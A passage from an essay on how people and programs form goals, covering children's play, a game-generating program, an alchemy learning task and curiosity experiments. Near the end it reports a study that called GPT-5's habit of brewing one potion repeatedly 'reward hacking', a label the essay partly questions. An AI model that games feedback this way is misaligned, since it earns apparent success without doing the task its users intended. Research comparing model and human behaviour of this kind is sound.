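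The most familiar explanation is that children play because they enjoy it. This fits the child who put the stickers back, but it doesn't predict whether a child will enjoy the spiral more than running straight to the box. It is also compatible with the other explanations. Children may enjoy play because it was useful to their ancestors, much as people enjoy sugar because their ancestors needed energy.

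Chu and her colleagues' theory doesn't specifically predict that children will make things harder, since an arbitrary goal can also be easy. Chu and Schulz expect that children would run faster for 30 points in a made-up game than for the missing part of a toy, and would rather put pencils away in a box with a hole in the bottom than in an ordinary one, but they haven't tested either prediction. They also didn't check whether the children who followed the spiral had more or better ideas than those who walked straight to the stickers, so the claim that pointless goals lead to new ideas remains speculative.

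Other work by Chu, *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism* (2023), gives it some indirect support. It reports that adults and children will endorse an implausible guess without evidence, mainly because the guess answers the question they have in mind. So a question can lead people to take seriously ideas they would otherwise have dismissed, although that doesn't make the ideas good.

### Keeping a goal after choosing it

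Nora may also come to value her rule more once she has adopted it. In earlier experiments reported in *Because I want to*, Chu and Schulz (2022) asked adults to choose between two equally sad cases, such as a family of hungry kittens and a family of lost ones. One family always took more work to help, for instance 20 clicks instead of 5. Adults who saw the work before choosing took the harder job in an average of 1.14 trials out of four. Others chose a family first, then learned that theirs was the harder one to help. They could switch, but they took the harder job in an average of 2.89 trials. Four- to six-year-olds, who had to copy simple or complicated drawings, also tended to stay with their first choice.

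Sunk costs can't explain this, because nobody had done any work before the offer to switch. Chu and Schulz propose that a goal is rewarding from the moment a person adopts it, because the person immediately knows what to do next. If that is right, people care more about a goal once they adopt it, even if they adopted it because they already cared.

People may have stayed with their kittens for other reasons, such as not wanting to seem fickle. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, suggest that sticking to goals saves mental effort, shields people from interference and keeps them going when rewards are delayed. People could get these benefits without finding a new goal rewarding in itself. The adults' original concern for the kittens also seems to have mattered. On average, adults took the harder job in 0.85 out of two trials when the experimenters told them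 that their chosen family had already received help, compared with 1.41 when the family still needed it. Much of any value the choice added apparently depended on there being a problem to solve.

### Why the game appealed to them

In the paper-tower contest that Langland-Hassan describes, the pupils had to invent a way to reach their teacher's goal. The children on the spiral went a little further and changed the experimenter's goal of getting the stickers by adding a rule she hadn't asked for. This took some intelligence but not much imagination, because Chu and Schulz had deliberately laid out a path that suggested the rule.

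But the experimenter had told the children to play a game. A child who knows that games have rules could have adopted a rule to please her, just as KD may have sat through his trials to please the researchers. Chu and Schulz think this is unlikely. They suspect that children told to "do anything you want" would have invented richer and odder games, but they didn't test this.

The experiments also didn't measure why the game appealed to the children. Chu and Schulz report no ratings of how much fun the children had, and a child's choice of the spiral, like a rat's gnawing at a lever, doesn't separate wanting from liking. A Humean can say that the children already wanted to move around or to master something, and that their intelligence only found a new object for that desire. In PSI theory, the need for competence would be the existing desire. Chu and Schulz mention that children often cite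 autonomy and choice as what makes an activity playful, so the children may have been drawn to making the rule rather than following it.

One could test this by having an adult tell some children to follow the spiral and let others think of it themselves. If the children who thought of it kept going longer after the adult left, making the rule would seem to add to its appeal. Even then, thinking of a rule might not be enough to make a child want to follow it. Children who are hungry, ill or under stress play much less than others, although most could presumably still think of staying on the dots.

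## Adults who invent games, and a program that does the same

The children who followed the spiral only added a rule to an adult's errand. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, asked adults to invent a whole game. People recruited online explored a simulation of a child's bedroom containing balls, blocks, a bin, furniture and other ordinary objects, and each made up a game for one player. The game had to have a scoring system and use only what was in the room. People wrote down the rules and guessed how many points they would score, and could then try the game and revise it. The task took 44 minutes on average and paid $10, plus $2 if the game met the requirements.

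Davidson and colleagues ended up with 98 games. In one, the player throws a ball at a wall and catches it; in another, the player stacks five kinds of block in a set order. The researchers rewrote each game by hand as a small computer program, then built the Goal Program Generator, which produces new games. The generator has no wish to play them, so if its games are as good as people's, one might conclude that making goals takes intelligence but no emotion.

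### Goals as programs that score behaviour

The program for a game takes a record of what a player did and what happened to the objects, and works out a score. Davidson and colleagues call this score a reward, but it is only a number, and nobody has to enjoy getting it. A simple ball-into-bin game might look like this:

```
GAMEPLAY   count a throw each time that
             first     the player is holding a ball
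             then      the ball is moving and nobody is holding it
             finally   the ball has stopped and is in the bin
SCORING    1 point for each throw counted
```

Suppose Priya throws a ball that lands in the bin and stays there. All three conditions are met in the right order, so she gets a point. Her next ball bounces out and stops on the floor, so it fails the last condition and scores nothing. She then leans over the bin and drops a third ball in. The program counts this as a throw because the ball was moving and nobody was holding it, so she gets another point. If that seems too easy, she can change the first condition to require the player to stand on the rug. Like the children's spiral, this makes an easy task harder for the sake of the game.

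Each of these games changes one part of the original:

| Part | New version | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|
| First | The player is holding a ball and standing on the rug | Throw into the bin from a distance |
| Then | The ball is moving, nobody is holding it, and it touches a wall | Bounce the ball off a wall into the bin |
| Finally | The ball has stopped and is on the top shelf | Land the ball on the shelf |
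| Scoring | 1 point for each throw counted, minus 1 for each miss | Throw only when fairly sure |
| Setup (added) | The bin is on the bed | Throw into a raised bin |

Someone who knows three ways to start a throw, two ways for the ball to travel and four places for it to land can combine these nine parts into 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 games. One participant changed both the setup and the landing place, telling players to put the bin on the bed with the dog bed next to it and throw dodgeballs at either.

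Programs can also give partial credit. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) turns a goal in plain English, such as potting the 9-ball without touching a cushion, into a program that reports what share of its conditions the player met. If the program has only those two conditions, a player who leaves the ball where it is gets half the credit, because the ball hasn't touched a cushion. The score measures only the program's conditions, which may not quite match what the player wanted.

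Some goals are hard to write this way. Davidson and colleagues give the example of wanting to do well in school. The cellist's goal of getting through a quartet without stopping would be easy enough to score, but the goal of becoming a musician would not. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, also doubt that maximizing future reward adequately defines every goal.

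Rewriting a game as a program might change it. The longer preprint of the bedroom study, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), reports that the researchers checked for this by running each program on its inventor's own play. Of the 98 inventors, 86 did at least one thing specified in their program, and 56 did everything. Some of the other 42 may have found their game too hard, and some may not have cared to play, since playing earned them nothing extra. Some of the translations may also have been wrong.

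### Old parts in new games

To find out how much the games had in common, Davidson and colleagues broke them into small structures and ignored which objects were involved, so holding a ball and holding a block counted as the same structure. They found 126 structures. The most common, an object moving while nobody holds it, occurred 62 times. The five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all uses, and three of those five are enough to describe throwing a ball into a bin.

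At the other extreme, 63 structures occurred only once. One participant's game asked players to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. It contained two structures that nobody else used. The researchers hadn't asked for original games, but many people invented something unlike anyone else's.

The one-off structures make up half of the kinds of structure in the games but only about 12 per cent of the uses, so people built their games mostly from parts that other people also used. This fits the idea that people make new goals largely by recombining familiar pieces, occasionally adding an unusual one. If so, inventing a goal takes less imagination than it might seem to.

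But each person contributed only one game, so the figures show that different people's games share parts, not that anyone made a game by combining parts they already had in mind. The games may share parts because everyone had similar toys and most people had presumably seen basketball. The researchers also designed the programming language around these games and built it from reusable pieces, so they were bound to find some reuse. Several games from the same person would be better evidence. In a follow-up study, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), people invented a goal for each of five levels of a ball-launching game. Data of this kind could show whether people reuse their own ideas.

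The bedroom games also reflect a good deal of physical common sense. In games that were only about throwing, people mostly used balls, and for building they mostly used blocks. A few people had players throw blocks, but nobody had them stack balls. People rarely if ever proposed throwing a chair or the laptop. One person who chose a large beach ball specified that it should land *on* the bin, because it wouldn't fit inside. People could handle everything in the room before writing their rules, so it is hard to say how much of this they already knew. Either way, they had narrowed the possibilities to things a player could do, which takes intelligence.

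### How the generator works

A computer can easily string conditions together at random, but most of the results are useless. The language allows a game in which the bin has to end up inside the ball. The generator therefore needs a way to tell good games from bad ones, which Davidson and colleagues call a fitness function:

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

Here g is a game, and φ(g) is a list of 89 numbers between 0 and 1 that describe it. They cover such things as how long the program is, whether it contains redundant conditions and whether its parts refer to the same objects. θ is a list of 89 weights. To get the fitness score, the computer multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. With three features and invented weights, the calculation might go like this:

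| Feature | Weight | A person's game | A spoiled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles other people's programs | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of conditions that some player has met | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Names the same object twice in one condition | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Fitness score** | | **7.0** | **0.3** |

The computer learns the weights by comparing people's games with spoiled copies. To spoil a game, it deletes a randomly chosen piece of the program and grows a random one in its place, which is usually grammatical but out of place. It made 1,024 copies of each game, or 100,352 in all. Training then adjusts the weights to bring this fraction as close to 1 as possible for every game that a person made:

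e^f(person's game) / (e^f(person's game) + the sum of e^f(copy) over the spoiled copies)

With only the two games in the table, the fraction is e^7 / (e^7 + e^0.3), or about 0.999. If all the weights were zero, both games would score 0 and the fraction would be 0.5.

According to Davidson and colleagues, the two features with the largest weights measure how closely a program resembles the programs of human games, one overall and the other in its gameplay section. The feature with the third-largest weight is the share of the program's conditions that someone had satisfied while playing in the room.

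To produce games, the generator uses a search method called MAP-Elites, which resembles breeding. It has an archive with 2,000 slots, each for a different type of game. The type depends on which kinds of throwing, stacking and sorting a game includes, how many there are, and whether the player has to set anything up first. The search works as follows:

1. The computer writes random programs and puts some of the fittest in the archive. It doesn't start from any of the human games.
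2. It picks a game from the archive at random and changes it, for instance by regrowing a piece, deleting one or swapping pieces with another game.
3. It calculates the new game's fitness and works out which slot it belongs in.
4. If the slot is empty, the new game goes in. If not, the fitter of the two games stays.

The computer made just over six million such attempts. Suppose the slot for games with a single throwing element and no setup holds a game with a fitness of 30. A new game of the same type with a fitness of 32 would replace it. A game that combined throwing with stacking could survive with a fitness of only 20 if its own slot was empty. Having separate slots keeps the games varied. Simple ball-throwing games have the highest fitness, so a search for fitness alone would probably produce little else.

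The fitness of the generated games fell drastically when the researchers stopped the computer from recombining games by swapping pieces between them. Knowledge of the room also mattered. Participants had at some point done every part of 76 per cent of the games generated with the full fitness function, but of only 29 per cent of those generated without the two features that measure feasibility. The tests show that a program can produce workable goals by recombination when something filters the results, though people may invent games in some other way.

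### What people thought of the games

The 98 human games fall into 47 of the 2,000 slots. Davidson and colleagues call a generated game *matched* if it shares a slot with a human game and *unmatched* if it doesn't. One person's game was to stack five blocks in order, and the matched game was to put three blocks on top of the same tall block. Another matched game gives players 30 seconds to land dodgeballs on the top shelf. The generator wasn't merely copying, since only 7 of 30 matched games shared more than half of the relevant play with their human counterparts.

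A hundred people each rated three human games, three matched games and three unmatched ones on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which were which. Davidson and colleagues report these averages:

| | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
| Helpful for learning about the room | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.84 |
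| Difficult (3 is about right) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

None of the differences between human and matched games was statistically significant. In the main analysis, the unmatched games were rated less understandable, less fun to play, less fun to watch and less human-like than either. The real gap may be wider, because the researchers left out the ten unmatched games with the lowest fitness.

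The parts of an unmatched game often make sense separately but not together. In one, players stack blocks and throw golf balls into a bin, but lose four points for every ball that lands there. Someone who imagined playing it would probably notice the problem.

The similarity between human and matched games is less certain than it looks. The estimates for human-likeness are consistent with a real difference between them more than half as large as the difference between matched and unmatched games. People also disagreed a lot about the same game. Their agreement was 0.15 for human-likeness and 0.12 for fun, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They read all the games as descriptions written by the language model GPT-4, which may have removed some of what made the human games sound human. The result is still impressive for a generator that learned from 98 examples, but it applies to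 types of game that people had already invented.

Raters also found games with higher fitness easier to understand, more human-like and more fun to play, but less creative. Davidson and colleagues therefore think the fitness function had learned to give its highest scores to the most typical games. The games' variety came largely from the slots, which the researchers had designed.

### Whether making goals takes emotion

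The generator is good evidence that a system can do the first of the three jobs, coming up with a sensible possible goal, without feeling anything about that goal. Elliot's long lists of options suggested much the same about people. But a program for scoring dodgeballs landed on the top shelf can exist without anyone being committed to landing them there.

The follow-up with the ball-launching game makes this gap easy to see. There, people invented 394 goals, gave points for different outcomes and recorded their attempts. One person gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for breaking a box. Davidson and colleagues then tried to work out from a person's shots which of several goals they were pursuing. The scoring program alone can't do this, because it gives the value of every shot but doesn't predict which one a player will take. The researchers had to add an assumption that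 players tend to choose shots with higher values:

probability of a shot ∝ e^(value of the shot / T)

The smaller T is, the more strongly value influences the choice. The researchers' best estimate was 1.243, at which a shot worth two units more than another is about five times as likely to be chosen. If T were very large, the player would shoot almost at random, even with the same goal and scoring. KD, the patient with severe apathy, was a little like this before treatment. A program can represent a goal completely without specifying T.

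The bedroom study also provides little evidence about what people wanted, because it compares their ideas with a computer's and doesn't measure how much anyone wanted to carry them out. The inventors were paid, and fewer than six in ten completed their own game. The raters only read the descriptions, and they rated even the human games below "moderately fun".

Human wants may still have influenced the generator, because its standard of a good game came from the games that 98 people chose to propose. If they chose games they would have liked to play, their preferences are built into the weights, even though the generator has no wants of its own. Fitter games received higher fun ratings, which is consistent with this explanation. But fitter games were also easier to understand, and a clear game may sound more fun than a confusing one.

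Intelligence can judge whether a game is coherent and physically possible, so a rationalist could rightly point out that much of the standard has nothing to do with preference. But someone had to decide that these things should count. The researchers chose the features, and added new ones when they saw badly flawed games getting high scores. When they sampled programs from the grammar at random, without using fitness to guide the search, the results were much worse. Generating possible games was easy, but the judgement about which ones to keep came from people.

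This also limits what the generator shows about valuation. The fitness function rates some games above others, and the computer keeps or discards them accordingly. That is much like valuation, although it has no connection with playing the games. The generator therefore shows that a system can produce ideas for goals without feeling anything or wanting to pursue them. It doesn't show that anyone could come up with worthwhile goals without some way of ranking the possibilities.

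The program also doesn't show how people rank the games they think of. It goes through six million games in 44 minutes, which no person does. A person might imagine throwing a ball into the bin, find the prospect dull and move the bin onto the bed. A feeling would then be partly serving as the fitness function. Someone else might feel nothing about the same game and reject it because it is too easy to score well. Both would write down the same rules, so the rules wouldn't show whether a feeling was involved. The generator also does nothing until somebody runs it, much like the professor who thought of nothing between his neurologist's questions, so it can't explain why a person starts looking for a game.

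One could test how much human wanting contributes to the standard by training two game generators. The first would learn from games that people kept playing when they were free to stop, and the second from games that the same people had invented for pay and then abandoned. Suppose both generators produced equally clear and feasible games. If new players kept returning to the first generator's games but dropped the second's, the difference would have to come from something people want in a game besides its making sense. If they played both equally, wanting would contribute less to the standard than it seems to.

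## Choosing what to learn when nothing is at stake

Davidson and colleagues paid adults to invent games, and the children who followed the spiral had an adult to please. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) removed most of these outside incentives in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*. They let students repeatedly choose small goals, gave no reward for reaching them, and looked for a rule that would predict the students' choices.

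### The alchemy game

The 175 students, from the University of California, Berkeley, played alchemists in an online game. On each turn, a student picked one of six potions and added ingredients to a cauldron one at a time. Each potion had a fixed recipe of either two or four ingredients from a set of four. The student could use each ingredient only once, and the order mattered. An empty flask filled with colour if the student got the recipe right, and otherwise stayed empty.

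The computer picked the potions for the first 12 turns, so that everyone tried each one twice. The students then had six blocks of 24 turns in which they could choose any potion, even the same one every time. Finally, they took a surprise test in which they had to make each potion four times without feedback. They received course credit for taking part, but no points or money for filling flasks, and nobody told them to learn the recipes.

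Most of the students learned a good many recipes anyway. A recipe that uses two of the four ingredients has 4 × 3 = 12 possible sequences, and one that uses all four has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, so a guess has at most one chance in twelve of being right. In the test, the students were right 64 per cent of the time on average. They also didn't avoid the hard potions, choosing each four-ingredient potion in about 19 per cent of their free choices and each two-ingredient potion in about 15 per cent.

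One of the two long recipes consisted of two of the short ones in a row, though nobody told the students this. They took about 17 attempts on average to solve it, compared with 22 for the other long recipe, which contained neither of those short ones. They also chose the combined recipe less often, presumably because they finished with it sooner.

### Progress before the first success

Learning progress is the rate at which someone's performance improves. It can be a useful guide to what to work on, because performance doesn't improve on tasks the learner has already mastered or will never manage. A cellist guided by it would skip the scales she can already play and the concerto she can't, and work on a piece that went better today than yesterday.

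In the alchemy game, this gives no guidance until the first success, since performance stays at zero through every failure. But a failure can still bring the player closer. Molinaro and colleagues compare the situation to opening a combination lock by trial and error, where each wrong combination leaves one fewer to try. They call this *latent* learning progress and track it by what remains:

Share left to try = 1 − (different sequences tried ÷ possible sequences)

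The share drops to 0 as soon as the player finds the recipe. Suppose Hana is working on a two-ingredient potion. After one wrong attempt, she has 11 of the 12 sequences left, a share of 0.92. After nine different wrong attempts, she has three left, a share of 0.25. She hasn't succeeded at either point, but she is much closer to the answer after nine attempts than after one, provided she remembers what she has tried.

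The statistical model that best fitted the students' choices combines this share with recent success. With weights close to the students' averages, it is roughly:

chance of choosing a potion ∝ e^(−4 × recent success − 3 × share left to try)

If Hana had only three potions to choose from, the rule would give these chances:

| Potion | Recent success | Share left to try | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
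| Solved and practised | 1 | 0 | 3% |
| Nine of 12 sequences tried | 0 | 0.25 | 85% |
| One of 12 sequences tried | 0 | 0.92 | 12% |

Hana will probably stay with the potion she has nearly solved. Once she has solved it and brewed it a few times, her success counts against choosing it again, so she moves on. In the full model, these values adjust gradually with experience, which the example leaves out.

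Molinaro and colleagues compared five versions of the rule, all of which included recent success, by dividing the credit for explaining the students' choices among them. The version with the share left to try got 63 per cent of the credit, one that also included the hidden relations between recipes got 22 per cent, and the one with ordinary learning progress got 12 per cent. A habit of repeating the last choice would also keep students on a half-solved potion, but adding this habit to every version didn't change which one explained the choices best.

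The game was well suited to finding latent progress because the researchers designed it so that successes would be rare at first and each failure would rule something out. Earlier experiments, in which people chose among learning activities, found that ordinary learning progress matters too. When someone is learning the cello, a wrong note doesn't rule out one of twelve possibilities, so it is harder to say what share of the possibilities is left to try.

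### What the students may have wanted

The largest group, 75 students, learned nearly everything and got 86 per cent right in the test. One student described finding the easy recipes first, then practising all of them in turn, and finally picking potions at random to test their memory. Another 39 students switched often and learned little. A group of eight mostly repeated a few potions they could already make. When asked about strategy, one student who played this way said, "I used the one that let me win each time."

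For most students, intelligence seems to have influenced both which goal they pursued and how they pursued it. A student who kept track of failed recipes, or noticed that one recipe contained two others, had a different view of what was left to learn and so made different choices. But a student could know that a potion had three sequences left and not care, which in the formula would mean a weight of zero. The weights measure how strongly the students responded to what they knew, but they don't explain why the students responded.

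A Humean will say that the students already wanted to solve problems. A rationalist can say that the students recognised that being close to a solution is a reason to continue. Their choices fit both explanations, and also fit a wish to do what psychologists hope students will do, although that wish alone wouldn't explain the pattern in the table.

A filled flask on a screen is worth nothing in itself, so the students also had to treat it as a success. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) argue that people can give value to new, abstract outcomes like this, but that doing so initially uses working memory. In six experiments, people learned less well when they had more possible goals to keep in mind, and better when they could reduce the goals to a simple rule. Treating an arbitrary outcome as a success therefore takes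 some mental capacity, so intelligence does more than find the means to a goal.

### Risking a shock to learn a secret

The students gave up only time when they chose a potion, but in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would risk pain for knowledge they couldn't use. Curiosity here means wanting to know something even when it has no practical use.

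In the first experiment, 32 people watched short films of professional magicians and rated how curious they were about each trick. A wheel of fortune then showed their chance of winning a gamble, from about 17 to 83 per cent. If they accepted the gamble and won, they might learn after the experiment how the magician had done the trick, but if they lost, they could expect an electric shock. They had felt a sample of the shock beforehand and wore the electrodes throughout. On other trials the prize was food, and the researchers had asked them not to eat for a while before coming.

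People accepted fewer gambles as the risk of a shock rose, so they disliked the shocks. At a given risk, they accepted more gambles when they were more curious about the trick or more eager for the food. Across both kinds of prize, a one-unit rise in the rating, on the scale the researchers used in their analysis, roughly doubled the odds of accepting. For someone equally likely to accept or refuse, that would raise the chance of accepting from 50 to about 68 per cent. The researchers found no significant difference between tricks and food.

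Curiosity can therefore compete with the wish to avoid pain, as hunger can. Lau and colleagues never offered a choice between learning a secret and getting food, so the experiment doesn't show whether curiosity could outweigh hunger.

The researchers also tested whether curious people gambled because they thought they were more likely to win. They asked another 29 people to estimate their chances before deciding. Curiosity again predicted who gambled, but it didn't noticeably affect the estimates. For the magic tricks, the data favoured a model without any such effect by about 175 to 1. People with the same belief about the risk made different choices depending on how much they wanted to know, much as Hume would expect.

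Some people may find a shock interesting in itself. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes people who could shock themselves while they were supposed to be enjoying their own thoughts. Many of those who did said they were curious, for example about how two of the shocks would differ. Fewer people shocked themselves when they had been able to try the shocks first. Curiosity about shocks is unlikely to explain the gambles, because Lau's participants already knew what the shock felt like, and such curiosity wouldn't make anyone gamble more for a better trick.

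### Curiosity in the brain

Lau and colleagues then scanned 61 people's brains, using magic tricks for about half of them and trivia questions for the rest. When the trick, question or food appeared, the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum, was more active if the person went on to accept the gamble. While people were deciding, the caudate nucleus and the midbrain areas that contain dopamine neurons were also more active if they then accepted. The caudate is where the professor who thought of nothing had his strokes. Curiosity and food produced much the same pattern, except that one very small area responded slightly more to food.

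The researchers think curiosity involves incentive salience, the kind of "wanting" that Berridge studied in rats. In their data, people's ratings predicted activity in the accumbens, which predicted later activity in the caudate, which predicted acceptance. The statistical support for this whole sequence was thin (p = 0.044), and all of the evidence is correlational. The striatum also has functions other than processing reward, as the researchers acknowledge, so activity there in both conditions doesn't establish that the same process was at work.

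The scans also can't show how curiosity feels. According to an older theory, curiosity is unpleasant, and people seek answers to get rid of it. Lau and colleagues see little direct evidence for this, but they didn't ask their participants whether being curious felt good or bad. *The magic, memory, and curiosity fMRI dataset of people viewing magic tricks* classifies curiosity as an epistemic emotion, one that matters for gaining knowledge. Curiosity fits the broad definition of emotion fairly well, since it combines a feeling, a tendency to seek information, and an appraisal that something is unexplained.

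That appraisal depends on knowledge. According to *Magic Curiosity Arousing Tricks (MagicCATs)*, tricks make people want an explanation by strongly violating their expectations. A vanishing coin wouldn't puzzle someone who didn't know that coins stay where people put them. Intelligence therefore helps create the wish to learn the secret, as well as serving it. A Humean can reply, as with the children's games, that the coin only gave an older desire a new object.

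People of similar intelligence can still differ in curiosity. Lau and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies in which intellectual curiosity predicted academic performance even after allowing for intelligence. Memory is one likely reason, since *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli* cites evidence that people remember an answer better when they were curious about it, even if they weren't trying to memorise it. Curiosity may have helped the alchemy students in a similar way, as they didn't know a test was coming.

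### Whether naming a motive explains anything

Kou Murayama, who also worked on the shock experiments, thinks explanations that appeal to curiosity or a need for competence are often incomplete. Saying that the students learned recipes for either reason would be an explanation of this kind. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* (Murayama and Jach, 2025) takes the need for competence as its main example. Psychologists have used this need to explain why monkeys solve puzzles, why people study for years and why both explore without any obvious reward.

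Murayama and Jach object that a need for competence explains behaviour while nothing explains the need. They don't object that the explanation is circular, and it has some use because it can predict that people will seek out challenges nobody has yet observed them seeking. But the need works like a black box with a small person inside who supplies the motivation, and one then has to ask what motivates the small person. Hunger seems to avoid this problem because researchers can trace it partly to a lack of food in the body. Murayama and Jach think the comparison with hunger makes higher needs sound better understood than they are, because those needs have no known physical cause that simple.

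A black box is also hard to define. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether satisfying pupils' need for competence improves their maths marks. She has to decide whether to compare only pupils with equal self-esteem. If self-esteem is part of the need, doing so removes some of what she is trying to study. If it is separate, comparing pupils with different self-esteem may lead her to credit the need with an effect of self-esteem. Better data won't settle this, because nobody has said exactly what the need consists of.

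Murayama and Jach want psychologists to work out the processes that turn perception and memory into action, as an engineer would for a robot. On their view, motivation is a pattern that emerges from these processes and that people notice and name. The rule for choosing potions is a modest example of this approach. Without referring to competence or curiosity, it predicts that Hana will stay with a nearly solved potion and leave a solved one.

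The journal published 25 commentaries on their article. In *Motivational constructs*, Scarantino (2025) argues that such motives are real and causally powerful, not merely constructed by people. There is a good case for this even if motives emerge from smaller processes. A traffic jam is only cars and drivers, but it still makes people late for work. *Resurrecting the "black-box" conundrum* (2025) accepts some of the criticisms of research on motivation but argues that the claim to have dismantled the black box is poorly supported. The potion rule gives some reason to agree. It replaces a need for competence with two weights, which leaves less unexplained and is easier to test, but one can still ask where the weights come from, just as one could ask about the need.

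Another reply was that many theories of motivation already describe specific mechanisms. PSI theory, for instance, lists needs and describes how they compete, but it doesn't explain why competence is a need.

If Murayama and Jach are right, their argument weakens both sides of the older dispute. A Humean may say that the students must have wanted to learn, and a rationalist may credit practical reason, but neither has explained how that desire or reasoning works.

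### Language models in the alchemy game

If intelligence were enough to produce human-like choices of goals, a capable computer program might choose potions much as people do. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They turned the game into text and gave it to five language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Four were general-purpose models. The fifth, Centaur, had extra training on people's choices in psychology experiments. Each model played 50 times and was given the full record of its earlier turns.

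To measure how widely a player spread their choices, the researchers used entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of turns spent on each potion. A player who always picks the same potion scores 0, one who splits the turns equally between two potions scores ln 2 (about 0.69), and one who picks all six equally often scores ln 6 (about 1.79).

| Player | Goal entropy | Repeated the last potion | Success in free play | Success in surprise test |
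|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it over and over. It filled more than twice as many flasks as the students but then did badly in the test, scoring 17 per cent or less in half of its runs, about what a player would get by knowing one recipe in six. Qwen3 played similarly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept choosing the first potion on the list without ever finding its recipe. Gemini learned nearly everything and spread its choices almost as widely as people did, though the difference in entropy was statistically significant.

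None of the models searched quite as people did. Many students tried ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, so that they only had to remember how far they had got. They did this about 13 times each on average, compared with fewer than four for any model. Models have less need for such a method because they can reread every earlier turn, but cutting back their record of the game didn't make them use it more. When the researchers combined all their measures, every model differed more from the person most like it than people typically differed from one another.

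A second game gave similar results. Players filled fishing nets with one kind of sea creature at a time and lost their catch if they switched to another. People tend to stay with their first choice after switching has become the better option. GPT-5 stayed even longer, Claude hardly ever switched, and Centaur switched too soon. Gemini's choices were close to people's, but the human data from this game were public, so it may have learned from them during training.

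Molinaro, August and colleagues also mention *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 paper in which Lu and colleagues found that the tasks people came up with differed from those of GPT-4o, an older model.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since these runs, so the table may not describe the best models now available. The same paper includes one later model, GPT-5.4, which played the original game through a web page. Its entropy was 0.30 and its test score 18 per cent. It often repeated the same potion and ingredients whether or not they worked. However, it had to use the screen as a person would, and difficulty doing so could explain some of this.

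### Why the models chose differently

The instructions may explain part of the difference. They described a game in which players create potions, and nobody told the models to learn all six recipes. Molinaro, August and colleagues call GPT-5's behaviour reward hacking, which means exploiting a known way of getting good feedback. But if the task is to create potions, brewing one that works is sensible. The students had much the same instructions and mostly did something else, so the instructions alone can't explain the difference. They may still influence a program trained to do what users ask more than they influence a student with half an hour to fill.

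Telling GPT-5 to act as a student earning course credit left its entropy at 0.08. Asking the models to reason in up to 100 words before each choice raised Qwen3's entropy from 0.20 to 0.73 and Gemini's to 1.70, which was not significantly different from people's. The same request lowered GPT-5's entropy to 0.04. The main runs used GPT-5's lowest reasoning setting, so they don't show what it would choose after thinking at length. The researchers don't report telling any model about the final test in advance. Doing so would have been a simple way to find out whether GPT-5 could learn the other recipes when it had a reason to.

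Training probably matters too, since models that are all good at answering questions behaved very differently from one another. Centaur's extra training brought its entropy fairly close to people's, but Centaur learned very little. It seems to have picked up the habit of moving between potions without finding and remembering recipes, which is what made the habit useful for most students. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) claims the first explicit evidence that language models, like rats, can improve at a task by exploring it without reward, but this is a separate question from what models choose to explore.

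It is also possible that most of the models lack intrinsic motivation, the kind that makes a person pursue an activity for its own sake. The results are compatible with this but can't establish it. If repeating one potion shows that GPT-5 has no such motivation, then Gemini's wide exploration should show that Gemini has it, and few people would accept a potion game as enough evidence of that. The comparison does show that being good at a task doesn't ensure a human-like choice of goals, because GPT-5 was better than the students at filling flasks but much worse at choosing a range of things to learn.

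The researchers didn't measure emotion in the students or the models, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about it. Most students might have moved from one potion to the next because they were bored, or they might have moved on calmly after deciding that they had nothing more to learn from it. Eight students played a little like GPT-5, repeating what they could already do, but they may just have wanted an easy half-hour. Their choices don't show that they lacked feelings or curiosity.

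## Coming to value something new

Irene has joined a university course on classical music because she wants to come to love the music. For now, she finds most symphonies too long, pinches herself to stay awake and promises herself chocolate if she gets to the end. Her story is modelled on that of a student in *Aspiration*, a book by the philosopher Agnes Callard.

The alchemy students could be curious about a recipe before they knew it. Irene wants something harder to get. She wants to care about symphonies, which stir fairly little feeling in her. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, takes from Samuel Scheffler the view that valuing something consists of believing that it is good, responding to it emotionally, treating it as a source of reasons to act, and feeling that these responses are warranted. Callard believes that opera is good, but people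 who know her would be mystified if she went to Germany to hear some. Irene is in much the same position with symphonies, yet she keeps going to class. A love of music would explain why someone listens to it, but Irene has no such love, so something else must be moving her.

### Where deliberation starts

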